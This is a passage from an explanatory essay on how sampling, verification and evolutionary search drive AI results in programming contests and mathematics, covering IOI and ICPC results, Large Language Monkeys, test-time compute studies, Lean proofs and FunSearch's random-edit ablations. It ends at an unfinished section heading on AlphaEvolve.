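### From hand-designed selection to reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two such models on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants earn points for subtasks, which are often easier versions of the full problem, and may submit up to 50 times per problem.

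For the first model, o1-ioi, OpenAI designed a selection procedure much like AlphaCode's. The system sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask and grouped them by their outputs on 256 inputs that the model had helped to generate. It ranked the groups using the public tests, those generated inputs and a learned scoring function. The system scored 213 points in live competition. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score would have been 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal, so the model had produced enough correct programs for gold but the procedure did not select enough of them.

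OpenAI later ran a version of its next model, o3, on the same problems, and it scored 396 with 50 submissions per problem. The team drew 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. This procedure was much simpler than o1-ioi's, but it still used many samples and the contest's hidden tests.

With o3, some of the checking had moved into the model's work on each sample. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran it and its original solution on small inputs, and compared the outputs. A computer executed both programs, so the outputs did not depend on whether the model thought its solution was correct. But the model chose the tests and wrote the program it compared its solution against, so if it misread the problem, both programs could contain the same mistake.

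This changes the meaning of p. An AlphaCode sample was a single attempt at a program, while an o3 sample could include several attempts that the model tested and rejected before its final program. A higher p could therefore come from better first ideas, better checking, or both. OpenAI did not report o3's performance without code execution or apply o1-ioi's selection procedure to o3's programs. Its results show that a good enough model can reach gold with simple selection, but not whether better selection would improve the score further.

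Codeforces ratings are separate evidence that first attempts improved. o1-ioi earned a rating of 1807 before OpenAI added any selection. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised this to 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214. AlphaCode's estimated rating had been 1238 with its filter and clusters, although on different contests. The filter was indispensable for AlphaCode but only a useful addition for o1-ioi. However, o1-ioi could run code while it reasoned, so even its unfiltered rating includes some checking.

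The simple rule that worked for o3, submitting the programs with the longest reasoning, failed with another model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) drew 5,000 programs per subtask from gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, for the problems of IOI 2025. The rule scored 277 points, while random choice scored 300. When the team grouped the programs by behaviour and had the model compare representatives of the groups in pairs, the score was 447, enough for gold. The programs were the same for all three methods, so the whole difference came from selection.

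### The contests of 2025 and 2026

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and the best human team solved 11. Simon Willison quotes a statement by Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, who reports that the system's first submission was correct for 11 problems and that it solved the hardest on its ninth submission. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model generated the programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. OpenAI had built no special selection software for the contest.

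The contest's judge therefore contributed very little to this result. On 11 problems it only confirmed an answer that was already right. On the twelfth, its verdicts on nine submissions supplied at most about three bits of information. But some selection happened before the judge saw anything, and Samadi and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google disclosed few details of their methods. Each first submission could have been chosen from few candidates or many.

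Google's system, a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10 of the 12 problems. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, describe several agents that each propose a solution, run code and tests, and then revise their work based on all the attempts. At least this system still used external execution, though people no longer had to specify each step of the selection.

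*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), a more open account from NVIDIA, reports a small model's scores before and after it was trained for contests. On the IOI 2025 problems, the original model scored 130 points out of 600 with one sample per problem, and 272 with 200 samples and credit for the best result on each subtask. After training, it scored 291 with one sample and 461 with 200. As with AlphaCode's pre-training, the better model scored higher with one sample than the weaker one did with 200, but sampling still added 170 points to the better model's score.

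Most of the improvement came from imitation. Fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model raised the single-sample score from 130 to 280, and reinforcement learning added 11 more points. The model attempted each problem 16 times and was rewarded for programs that earned full credit on a test suite. This kind of training teaches the proposer from the verifier's verdicts, so later samples need less filtering. Like sampling, though, it depends on at least one attempt succeeding, and the model learns nothing from a problem on which all 16 fail. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, all 16 fail more than 98% of the time. When Ficek and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, its score rose only to about 149.

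The team unofficially entered a larger model in IOI 2026, under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. It drew 200 programs per problem in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth, submitted ten from each round, and used the scores to guide the next round. It scored 535 points, while the best human contestant scored 498.

For this run, Ficek and colleagues used a compressed version of the model so that they could draw enough candidates in the time available. It generated text 3.7 times as fast as the full version but scored lower with one sample on the 2025 problems, 52.8% compared with 59.4%.

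## Can a weak model with many samples match a strong one?

Using a weaker but faster model, as NVIDIA's team did for the 2026 Olympiad, helps only if the extra attempts make up for each attempt's lower chance of success. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the main controlled study of this question, Brown and colleagues gave the same problems to models of very different quality and generated up to 10,000 samples per problem.

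### Ten thousand attempts per problem

The study used five collections of problems. GSM8K contains grade-school math questions, and MATH contains high-school competition questions. CodeContests contains programming problems from the AlphaCode project. MiniF2F-MATH has 130 problems written in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. SWE-bench Lite contains issues, such as bug reports, from software projects on GitHub, and the model must edit the project's code so that its tests pass.

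The samples were independent, so the model never saw its earlier attempts or the verifier's results. On SWE-bench Lite, each attempt is a long exchange with software for reading and editing files, and Brown and colleagues stopped at 250 attempts per issue to save money.

| Problems | Model | Solved with one sample | Solved with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
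| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | Pythia, all eight sizes | 0% | 0% (10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct is an open coding model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its 56% beat the best single-attempt score of the time, 43%, set by a system that combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With one attempt each, GPT-4o did better than the DeepSeek model and two Llama-3 models on every collection tested. With enough samples, all three overtook GPT-4o's single-attempt score.

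The comparison favours the weaker models, because GPT-4o would also have solved more with 250 attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, the same tests were used to pick out a successful attempt and to grade it, but a programmer with a new bug often has no test for it yet.

The gains also vary widely between problems, which the averages don't show. Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, had an average p of one in 5,000 on CodeContests. If every problem had had that p, 10,000 samples per problem would have solved about 86% of them. They solved 7.1%, so nearly all of the model's correct programs must have been for a few problems.

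*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) re-analyses Brown's samples and finds the same unevenness in a much better model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers MATH questions correctly 27% of the time on average. If all the questions were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the rates measured for each question give only 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 questions.

### How many weak samples replace a strong one

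If a weak model solves a problem with probability p per sample, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The weak model matches one sample from a strong model when this chance reaches the strong model's success rate. If the strong model succeeds half the time and the weak one 1% of the time, the weak model needs 69 samples. If the weak model succeeds one time in a million, it needs about 693,000. With a sound verifier, the weak model is the better choice if those samples together cost less than one sample from the strong model.

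At 2024 prices, the weak model was often the cheaper choice. One attempt at a SWE-bench issue cost $0.0072 with the DeepSeek model and 18 times that, $0.13, with GPT-4o. On an issue that GPT-4o resolves half the time, the DeepSeek model would be cheaper if its own p were above 3.8%. Brown and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model five attempts per issue, and it solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. With one attempt per issue, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

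Which model does better depends on the task as well as the price. Brown and colleagues also compared the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3 using equal amounts of computation. The small model always had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the large one was almost always ahead on CodeContests, probably because the small model's p was too low on too many of the problems.

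Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples and found similar S-shaped curves for models within a family. The curves had about the same slope, but those of weaker models lay further to the right. Because the scale is logarithmic, this shift means that a weaker model needs a fixed multiple of the stronger one's samples to reach any given coverage. AlphaCode's larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in samples, but curves of this shape would also produce that pattern while coverage is still low.

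The pattern did not hold for the Pythia models on CodeContests, because they solved none of the problems. We therefore can't assume that a weak model will always match a strong one if it draws a predictable number of extra samples.

### No correct programs from Pythia

None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems. Brown's released data cover 140 of these problems, so each model wrote about 1.4 million programs without producing a correct one. Each model's average p was therefore very probably below about two in a million.

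Brown and colleagues guess that Pythia failed because its training data contained less code than the data for Llama and Gemma. They did not test this by training a Pythia model on more code. The number of parameters can't explain the failure, since Gemma-2B solved some of the problems with two billion parameters and the largest Pythia has 12 billion. The guess is also plausible because AlphaCode failed when it wasn't trained on contest problems.

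Pythia-160M, one of the smallest models in the family, nevertheless reached 57% on MATH, probably because short answers are easy to guess. The checker tests only the final answer, which is often a small whole number. If the answer is between 0 and 999, a program that guessed evenly among those numbers would have a p of one in 1,000, and 10,000 guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Pythia-160M's average p was about one in 370. A tendency to write plausible numbers could account for much of that without any ability to solve the questions. Guessing is less likely to work on contest problems, because a program must give the right output on every hidden test.

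Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the listed answer to a GSM8K question, though they did not examine Pythia's reasoning. More than 90% of the solutions used valid steps, even on questions the model rarely got right, so luck is not a general explanation for high coverage. One question had a wrong listed answer, and three of the 105 solutions counted as correct because they matched it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, so the weaker model scored higher on this question because of its mistake.

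### Easy questions and hard ones

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a larger model or let a smaller one work longer on each question. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared these options on 500 MATH questions. For the smaller model, they trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its answers. They also tried searching with a second model that scored each step of a solution. The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once.

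For fairness, the comparison counts the computation for both training and answering. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and generating a token takes about two per parameter. A model 14 times as large therefore takes about 14 times as much computation to train and to run. How much computation the small model can use on each question, within the same total as the large one, depends on how much text it will generate over its lifetime. If it generates 0.16 times as much text as it was trained on, it can use about 258 times its usual computation on each question. If it generates 22 times as much, it can use only about 16 times.

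A small model given extra computation usually beat the larger model on easy and intermediate questions when the models would generate little text. The larger model was usually better on hard questions, or when the models would generate a lot of text. The extra computation helped the small model very little on the hardest questions.

Part of this follows from how Snell and colleagues defined difficulty. They sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the small model answered correctly in 2,048 samples, so the hardest group has the lowest p, and even a few hundred samples may all fail there. But the larger model did better on the hard questions while answering each only once, so its extra training had raised p where sampling from the small model could not make up for a low p. Snell and colleagues chose MATH because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already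 has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty lies in drawing inferences from it. It should be harder for extra computation to make up for missing facts.

Adding a second weak model doesn't help much with the hard questions either, because models tend to fail on the same ones. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B across the 128 MATH questions. On 38 of them, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, combining the two would have added about 5 percentage points to the share of questions solved, but it added only 1.6. Much stronger systems share failures too. On SWE-bench Verified, another selection of GitHub issues, all 175 submitted systems failed to resolve the same 26 of the 500 issues.

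### The ceiling that imperfect tests impose

Even on problems where a weak model's p is high enough, it can catch up only if the verifier recognises its correct answers. Stroebl and colleagues point out that no sampling budget lets a weak model match a strong one if the strong model's single samples are correct more often than the weak model's samples that pass the tests. Several of the models they tested fell short of GPT-4o even with an unlimited budget, mostly because of tasks with poor tests.

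Iyengar repeated part of this work with 17 models and found what looks like the opposite. On the HumanEval programming tasks, about 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but these figures are the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl's ceiling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong. A larger share of a strong model's wrong programs pass, probably because its mistakes are subtler, but it writes far fewer wrong programs.

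Suppose the strong model is correct 90% of the time and the weak one 10% of the time, that all correct programs pass the tests, and that wrong ones pass at the rates Iyengar measured. About 3% of the strong model's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. With unlimited samples on a problem like this, the weak model would return a correct program 88% of the time, slightly less than the 90% the strong model achieves with one sample and no tests.

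Without an external verifier, sampling stops helping much sooner. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Accuracy rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4% when they selected answers by taking the most common one, using a model trained to score answers, or combining the two methods. Other language models are also unreliable checkers. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to MATH questions were judged correct by at least six of eight models.

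### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics should suit weak models best, because a proof checker such as Lean should accept only valid proofs. In 2024 Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 complete attempts at each high-school-level theorem in MiniF2F-MATH, and it proved more theorems than GPT-4o did with one attempt at each.

By 2026 companies were producing formal proofs too long for a system to get right in a single sample. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean came to 13 million lines. A model that made one mistake per million lines would have about a two in a million chance of writing them all correctly in one pass. The system must have checked parts of the proof and repaired them along the way. Lean makes this possible because it can check each intermediate result separately.

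The number of complete attempts is therefore a poor measure of the work such a proof took, and time is a more natural one. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) starts from a rule of thumb that a person takes 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of a research paper takes 20 times as long, formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, would take a person 132,800 hours. OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours. That time could include any number of failed attempts at individual steps, and many agents may have worked in parallel.

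A proof checker also doesn't check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so someone else must. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version. An error that made a theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong claim.

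Reading the statement can be a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. According to Xena, understanding the theorem's statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions.

### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that the model tried about 4,000 problems. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried and fully solved about 6%. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

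If each prompt counts as one sample, k was 1 for most of these results, compared with a million for AlphaCode's largest runs. Most of the 372 results were proofs or disproofs of general statements. Only 78 were counterexamples, which are most obviously suited to guess-and-check because one object that passes the check is enough to disprove a claim.

OpenAI still had to separate the successes from the failures among 4,000 problems, and a proof checker could have done only part of that work. According to Xena, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. For Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, the code proves a corollary from the paper instead. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

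Counting prompts also leaves out the search that goes on within a single answer. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate that this uses 1 million to 20 million tokens and costs very roughly $100 to $1,000. They conclude that OpenAI can't have used swarms of 10,000 agents for these results, as it had for earlier ones. One result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computation.

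If a short attempt took 1,000 tokens, the same amount of text would hold 1,000 to 20,000 attempts, a range that includes the number Brown and colleagues used. The October results therefore show that one prompt was usually enough to start the search, not that the model found its proofs with little search. OpenAI's announcement gives only the total computation, so it is unclear how much went into one continuous line of reasoning and how much into parallel attempts.

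Search within a chain of reasoning differs from repeated sampling because later attempts can use what went wrong in earlier ones. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the writer Cal Newport making a similar point about an earlier OpenAI result, a counterexample to an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Newport says that a model that "thinks out loud" can approximate something like memory. But unless the model can run a checker as it works, it also has to notice its own mistakes. A weak model may use its whole budget building on an early error, whereas independent samples at least start afresh.

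Snell and colleagues measured the trade-off between revising an answer and starting afresh on a small scale. Ordinary prompting did not make models of the time good at revising their answers, so the team trained PaLM 2 on wrong attempts followed by better ones. On easy questions, spending the whole budget on one chain of revisions worked best. Harder questions often needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts, perhaps because the model's first approach was more likely to be wrong. Choosing the mixture according to difficulty gave better results with 64 samples than independent sampling did with 256.

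## Can random changes replace the language model in evolutionary search?

Biological evolution works with random variation, so an evolutionary search might not need a language model. FunSearch provides the most direct test, because its developers replaced the model with random edits and kept the rest of the system the same. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the system and its best-known results, which concern cap sets.

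### Cap sets and admissible sets

A cap set is a collection of vectors with no three on a line. Here, a vector is a list of n digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different vectors lie on a line if, at every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. In two dimensions (n = 2) there are nine vectors, and the largest cap sets contain four of them, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Adding 22 would put 00, 11 and 22 on a line.

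Nobody knows the exact size of the largest cap set in more than six dimensions. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 vectors until FunSearch found one with 512.

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest size grows with n. The vectors that contain only 0s and 1s form a cap set of size 2^n, so the growth rate is at least 2 per dimension. Before FunSearch, the best lower bound was 2.2180 and the best upper bound was 2.756.

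People raise the lower bound by building admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. Each vector in an admissible set has n digits, of which exactly w are not zero. No two vectors have their nonzero digits in exactly the same positions, so the set can't have more vectors than there are ways to choose w positions out of n. Any three vectors must also have a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2. A set that reaches the size limit is called full-size and written I(n,w). I(15,10), the target of the replacement experiment, has 3,003 vectors.

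### What people write and what the model writes

People first write a skeleton, a program that stays fixed throughout the search. For cap sets and admissible sets, it is a simple greedy procedure. It gives every possible vector a priority, then goes through them from highest to lowest, adding each one that doesn't break the rules. Every set it builds is therefore valid, and the set's score is its size.

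The language model writes only the priority function, the part that turns a vector into a number. The first version returns zero for every vector. Each prompt contains two earlier versions, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the opening line of a third. The model completes the third version. The system then runs it and stores it with its score, unless it crashes or takes too long.

The stored programs live in several separate populations, or islands. Every four hours the system clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. This keeps the search from getting stuck on one unpromising idea. When the system picks programs for a prompt, it favours those with high scores, and shorter ones when scores are identical.

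The team used Codey, a Google model fine-tuned on code, and chose it for speed over quality. Finding I(15,10) took about two million programs. The team estimated that repeating the experiment with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, would take two days on 15 graphics processors and cost $800 to $1,400.

Davis is nearly right that the prompt leaves out the mathematical problem, but it keeps two descriptions of it. The published skeleton for this search begins with the line "Finds large symmetric admissible sets", and a comment explains that the function returns the priority for adding a vector to the set. The team's rules for building prompts delete the other functions but keep these descriptions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model makes little use of such context. They see the model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally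 contain an interesting idea.

### Random edits in place of the model

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports five runs each with Codey, StarCoder and random edits. Codey found the full I(15,10) in two of its five runs. StarCoder never did, but its sets were large enough to improve on the earlier bound of 2.2180. Every run with random edits fell at least 240 vectors short of the full set, even after more than 50 million programs.

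Davis obtained exact figures for Codey's best run from one of the developers:

| Proposer | Programs generated | Vectors short of 3,003 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting function) | 0 | 1,161 |
| Random edits | over 50 million | at least 240 |
| Codey, best run | 840 | 468 |
| Codey, best run | 88,548 | 75 |
| Codey, best run | 1,732,100 | 0 |

The starting function ranks all vectors equally, so the skeleton alone supplies 1,842 vectors, or 61% of the full set. Random edits raised this to at most 92%. Codey's best run passed 92% with fewer than 90,000 programs, while the random runs never passed it with more than 500 times as many. Random edits take much less computation to generate than a model's programs, so comparing equal numbers of programs would be unfair. But the random runs had stopped improving, so generating more programs would probably not have helped.

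The random operator inserted new variables computed with arithmetic or common numerical functions, and it deleted or altered existing operations. It also had help that the language model didn't, because its developers tuned it so that it could reproduce some of the best programs FunSearch had already found. Even knowing those programs, they kept discovering operations they had to add by hand. An operator designed without known solutions would presumably have done worse.

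However, the supplement's list of permitted operations contains no loops or conditions, and the published program that builds the full I(15,10) consists mostly of both. The random operator may have been unable to write such a program, in which case its p would be zero and no number of samples would help. A random operator with more operations might get further, although it would also have more useless edits to choose from. The experiment therefore can't separate two advantages of the language model, the range of programs it can write and its ability to pick promising ones within that range.

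Even so, the random runs did better than the developers expected, and they credit the skeleton and the evolutionary procedure for this. The skeleton also deserves credit because it made the search smaller for all three proposers. By the time of this experiment, people had used FunSearch's earlier results to narrow the search to symmetric sets. The skeleton for I(15,10) therefore ranks 2,432 symmetric patterns and expands the chosen ones into vectors, instead of ranking about 3.1 million vectors.

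### Removing the other parts

The team also removed other parts of FunSearch one at a time, again with five runs each and Codey as the proposer. One version had no evolution, so the model answered the same starting prompt every time. Another had a single island. In a third, the model had to write code that ordered all the candidates, without a ready-made structure for scoring them one by one. None of these three found the full set. A version with one earlier program in each prompt found it in one run out of five.

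Removing evolution or the skeleton hurt the results most. Without evolution, each attempt had to produce an excellent priority function on its own, and more than two million attempts were not enough. Evolution lets the system keep partial progress, which is the advantage of staged selection. But the runs with random changes also used evolution, so evolution alone was not enough. Removing the skeleton was a fairly mild test, because a greedy procedure still built the set from the model's ordering and enforced the rules.

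Differences of one or two successes in five runs mean little. If StarCoder's true success rate were 40%, it would still fail all five runs in 8% of such experiments. In the eight-dimensional cap set problem, only four of 140 runs found the set of 512 vectors. At that rate, someone who tried five runs would miss it 87% of the time and would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of finding it.

The supplement also compares FunSearch with a SAT solver, a general program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical constraints. For each target, the team ran 1,024 copies in parallel, each for at least 50 hours. Without extra help, the solver found I(9,5) but none of the larger sets, while FunSearch reached I(12,7). With constraints that a mathematician had worked out by hand, partly by guesswork, the solver reached I(11,7). FunSearch reached I(15,10) after people restricted it to symmetric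 sets.

The solver did not have the symmetry restriction, though, and might have done much better if it had only had to choose from 2,432 patterns. The comparison shows that searching for short programs can succeed where searching directly for vectors fails, but for I(15,10) it doesn't separate this advantage from the benefit of the symmetry.

### Why did the runs find symmetric sets?

The symmetry emerged from the search for I(12,7), which did not require it. Three of five runs found a full set, and all three sets were symmetric. The 12 positions divide into four groups of three, and rotating the digits within any group leaves the set unchanged.

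Fewer than 1% of full I(12,7) sets have this symmetry. Swapping the 1s and 2s at any position of a full set gives another full set, so a symmetric set has up to 4,096 variants. Only the 16 variants that swap either all three positions or none in each group are sure to be symmetric. If the three runs had picked full sets at random, the chance that all of them picked symmetric sets would have been less than one in a million.

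One explanation is that the search favours short programs. A program that applies one rule to several positions is shorter than one with a separate rule for each, and it produces more symmetric sets. FunSearch favours shorter programs when it builds prompts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that the model adds its own bias, because it learned from code written by people, who tend to reuse rules.

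The FunSearch paper connects the system's preference for shorter programs to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Davis rejects the connection. He points out that a program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility, so a search for the shortest program should find that one, even though it would take far too long to run. He also sees no good evidence that the language model prefers short code. His first objection is right about the strict definition, which ignores running time, but FunSearch discards programs that run too long, so it would never keep the brute-force program. His second objection doesn't affect FunSearch's explicit preference for shorter programs, which works whether or not the model tends to write them.

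The model may instead have learned from mathematical texts that good combinatorial constructions are often symmetric. The published results can't rule this out. If random edits on I(12,7) also found symmetric sets, the skeleton and the preference for short programs would be enough to explain the symmetry. But the team reported random edits only for I(15,10), where the skeleton already required symmetry. Another approach is to let the model rewrite programs many times without scoring them and see what kind of code it tends to produce. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) argues for studying the model separately from selection in this way.

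A tendency to reuse rules would count as world knowledge on problems with regular solutions. The model could have that tendency without knowing what an admissible set is.

People then recognised what the programs were doing. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the FunSearch researchers recall that they named the property, guessed that larger symmetric sets existed, and changed the input so that FunSearch looked only for those. The unrestricted search had raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The restricted search raised it to 2.2202, so about four-fifths of the total improvement came after people had restricted the search.

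*X-evolve* (2025), which also uses language models to evolve programs, has since raised the bound to 2.2203 with a larger admissible set. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved a bound above 2.2292. This improves on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch improved on the previous one. In earlier constructions, the small building blocks could not contain three points on a line. Lu's method allows this in the blocks and prevents it in the final set by other means. FunSearch could not have found this construction with its skeleton, because every program in its search space produces an admissible set.

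### When several changes must happen together

Random edits do worst when a program improves only after several changes at once. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Evolution through Large Models*, a year before FunSearch. They put up to five bugs into a short Python function that returns 0 if an even number of its four inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. The first four bugs each misnamed a variable, and the fifth changed a 2 to a 3. A single edit had to fix all the bugs in the function.

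The random operator's success rate fell exponentially with each added bug, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials. A language model with only 300 million parameters, trained on code changes from GitHub and programmers' descriptions of them, still succeeded. Adding more misnamed variables hardly affected its success rate, which dropped only with the fifth bug, a different kind of error.

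If a random edit had an independent 1 in 20 chance of making each of the five repairs, making all five at once would take 3.2 million attempts on average. A model that has learned to keep names consistent is very likely to correct all four misnamed variables once it corrects one, so its chances of making each repair can't be multiplied as if they were independent.

The random operator could not have succeeded here by letting evolution fix one bug at a time. Python stops with an error if even one variable has the wrong name, so a function with one wrong name does no better on the tests than a function with four. In FunSearch, a slightly better priority function usually gives a slightly larger set and so a higher score, which may be why random edits got as far as they did on I(15,10).

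The parity function is a textbook exercise, and a comment in the code described what it should return, so the model may have known the correct version. Lehman and colleagues got similar results with a quadratic formula, where the comment specified the correct version less precisely. When the formula had two wrong signs, the random operator did much worse than with one, but the model did as well as it had with one.

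They also used the model to evolve programs that describe walking robots in a two-dimensional simulator. Its original training data contained no such robots, but the search started from a few human-written designs and produced hundreds of thousands of working ones. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a model on some of these robots and their scores, then asked it to predict the scores of robots descended from a starting design it had not seen. The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the real scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. Even after training on many working robots, this small model could not usefully predict how an unfamiliar kind would move.

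### Later experiments with cheap models

If the language model mainly supplies plausible variations, a cheap one should do about as well as an expensive one. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models on the eight-dimensional cap set, with eight runs each. GPT-4o cost $20 per run, and its best sets averaged 388 vectors. Codestral Mamba, a small coding model, cost $0.50 per run and averaged 390. Price had little to do with results across three problems.

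None of these runs found more than 448 vectors, even though some of the models may have seen the program for 512 in their training data. The budgets were much smaller than FunSearch's, but spending more on a single run didn't help. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, eight short runs costing $4 in total reached 379 vectors, while two long runs costing $25 each reached 370 and 349. Ellenberg and colleagues suggest that the model may stick too closely to the earlier programs in its prompt.

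Changing the skeleton sometimes mattered more than changing the model. One of the three problems was to choose as many points as possible from a square grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. On a 64 by 64 grid, requiring the set to be symmetric raised the best result from 86 points to 96 without a larger budget. The best known result is 110. When the skeleton instead started with a full grid and removed points until no isosceles triangles were left, the evolved priority functions did worse on average than removing points at random.

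Weindel and Heckel (2025), in *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes*, found larger differences between models. Deletion-correcting codes are sets of bit strings that a receiver can still tell apart after some bits go missing. 44% of the programs GPT-4o mini wrote ran, compared with 16% for StarCoder2, an open model with 15 billion parameters. At best, GPT-4o mini needed 69,000 programs to find an optimal function, and StarCoder2 needed 120,000. But GPT-4o mini succeeded only after the researchers changed the prompt, for example by telling it to consider the structure of the strings. The same hint led StarCoder2 to an equivalent form of a construction from 1965, which may have been in its training data. So information about the task did help on this problem, at least with some models.

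Evolution also helped in a smaller test with a newer model. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting alone improved little after the first few proposals, while the evolutionary versions kept improving.

The results of such comparisons can depend on the budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, varying the number and length of runs. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one run was the best with forty. Most developers don't include a random baseline. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve their own code or settings for recommendation and ranking, and none of their developers had tried a random search with an equal budget.

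A high score can also be misleading, whether the proposal came from a language model or a random change. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs that generate codes for protecting quantum computers from errors. At first, the search converged on codes that store a lot of information but can't correct even one error. A widely used program for estimating error protection missed this flaw in 1.5 million trials, but an exact calculation found it in less than a second. Once such codes received low scores, the language model began to propose other kinds.

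## How much of AlphaEvolve's success comes from the model, the search and the people who set it up?

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in May 2025. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49, for methods that also extend to larger matrices, had stood for 56 years. The developers changed the models, the prompts and the search all at once, so no one can tell from the results alone which change mattered. Several teams have since run ablations on AlphaEvolve or on similar open systems.

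### What changed from FunSearch

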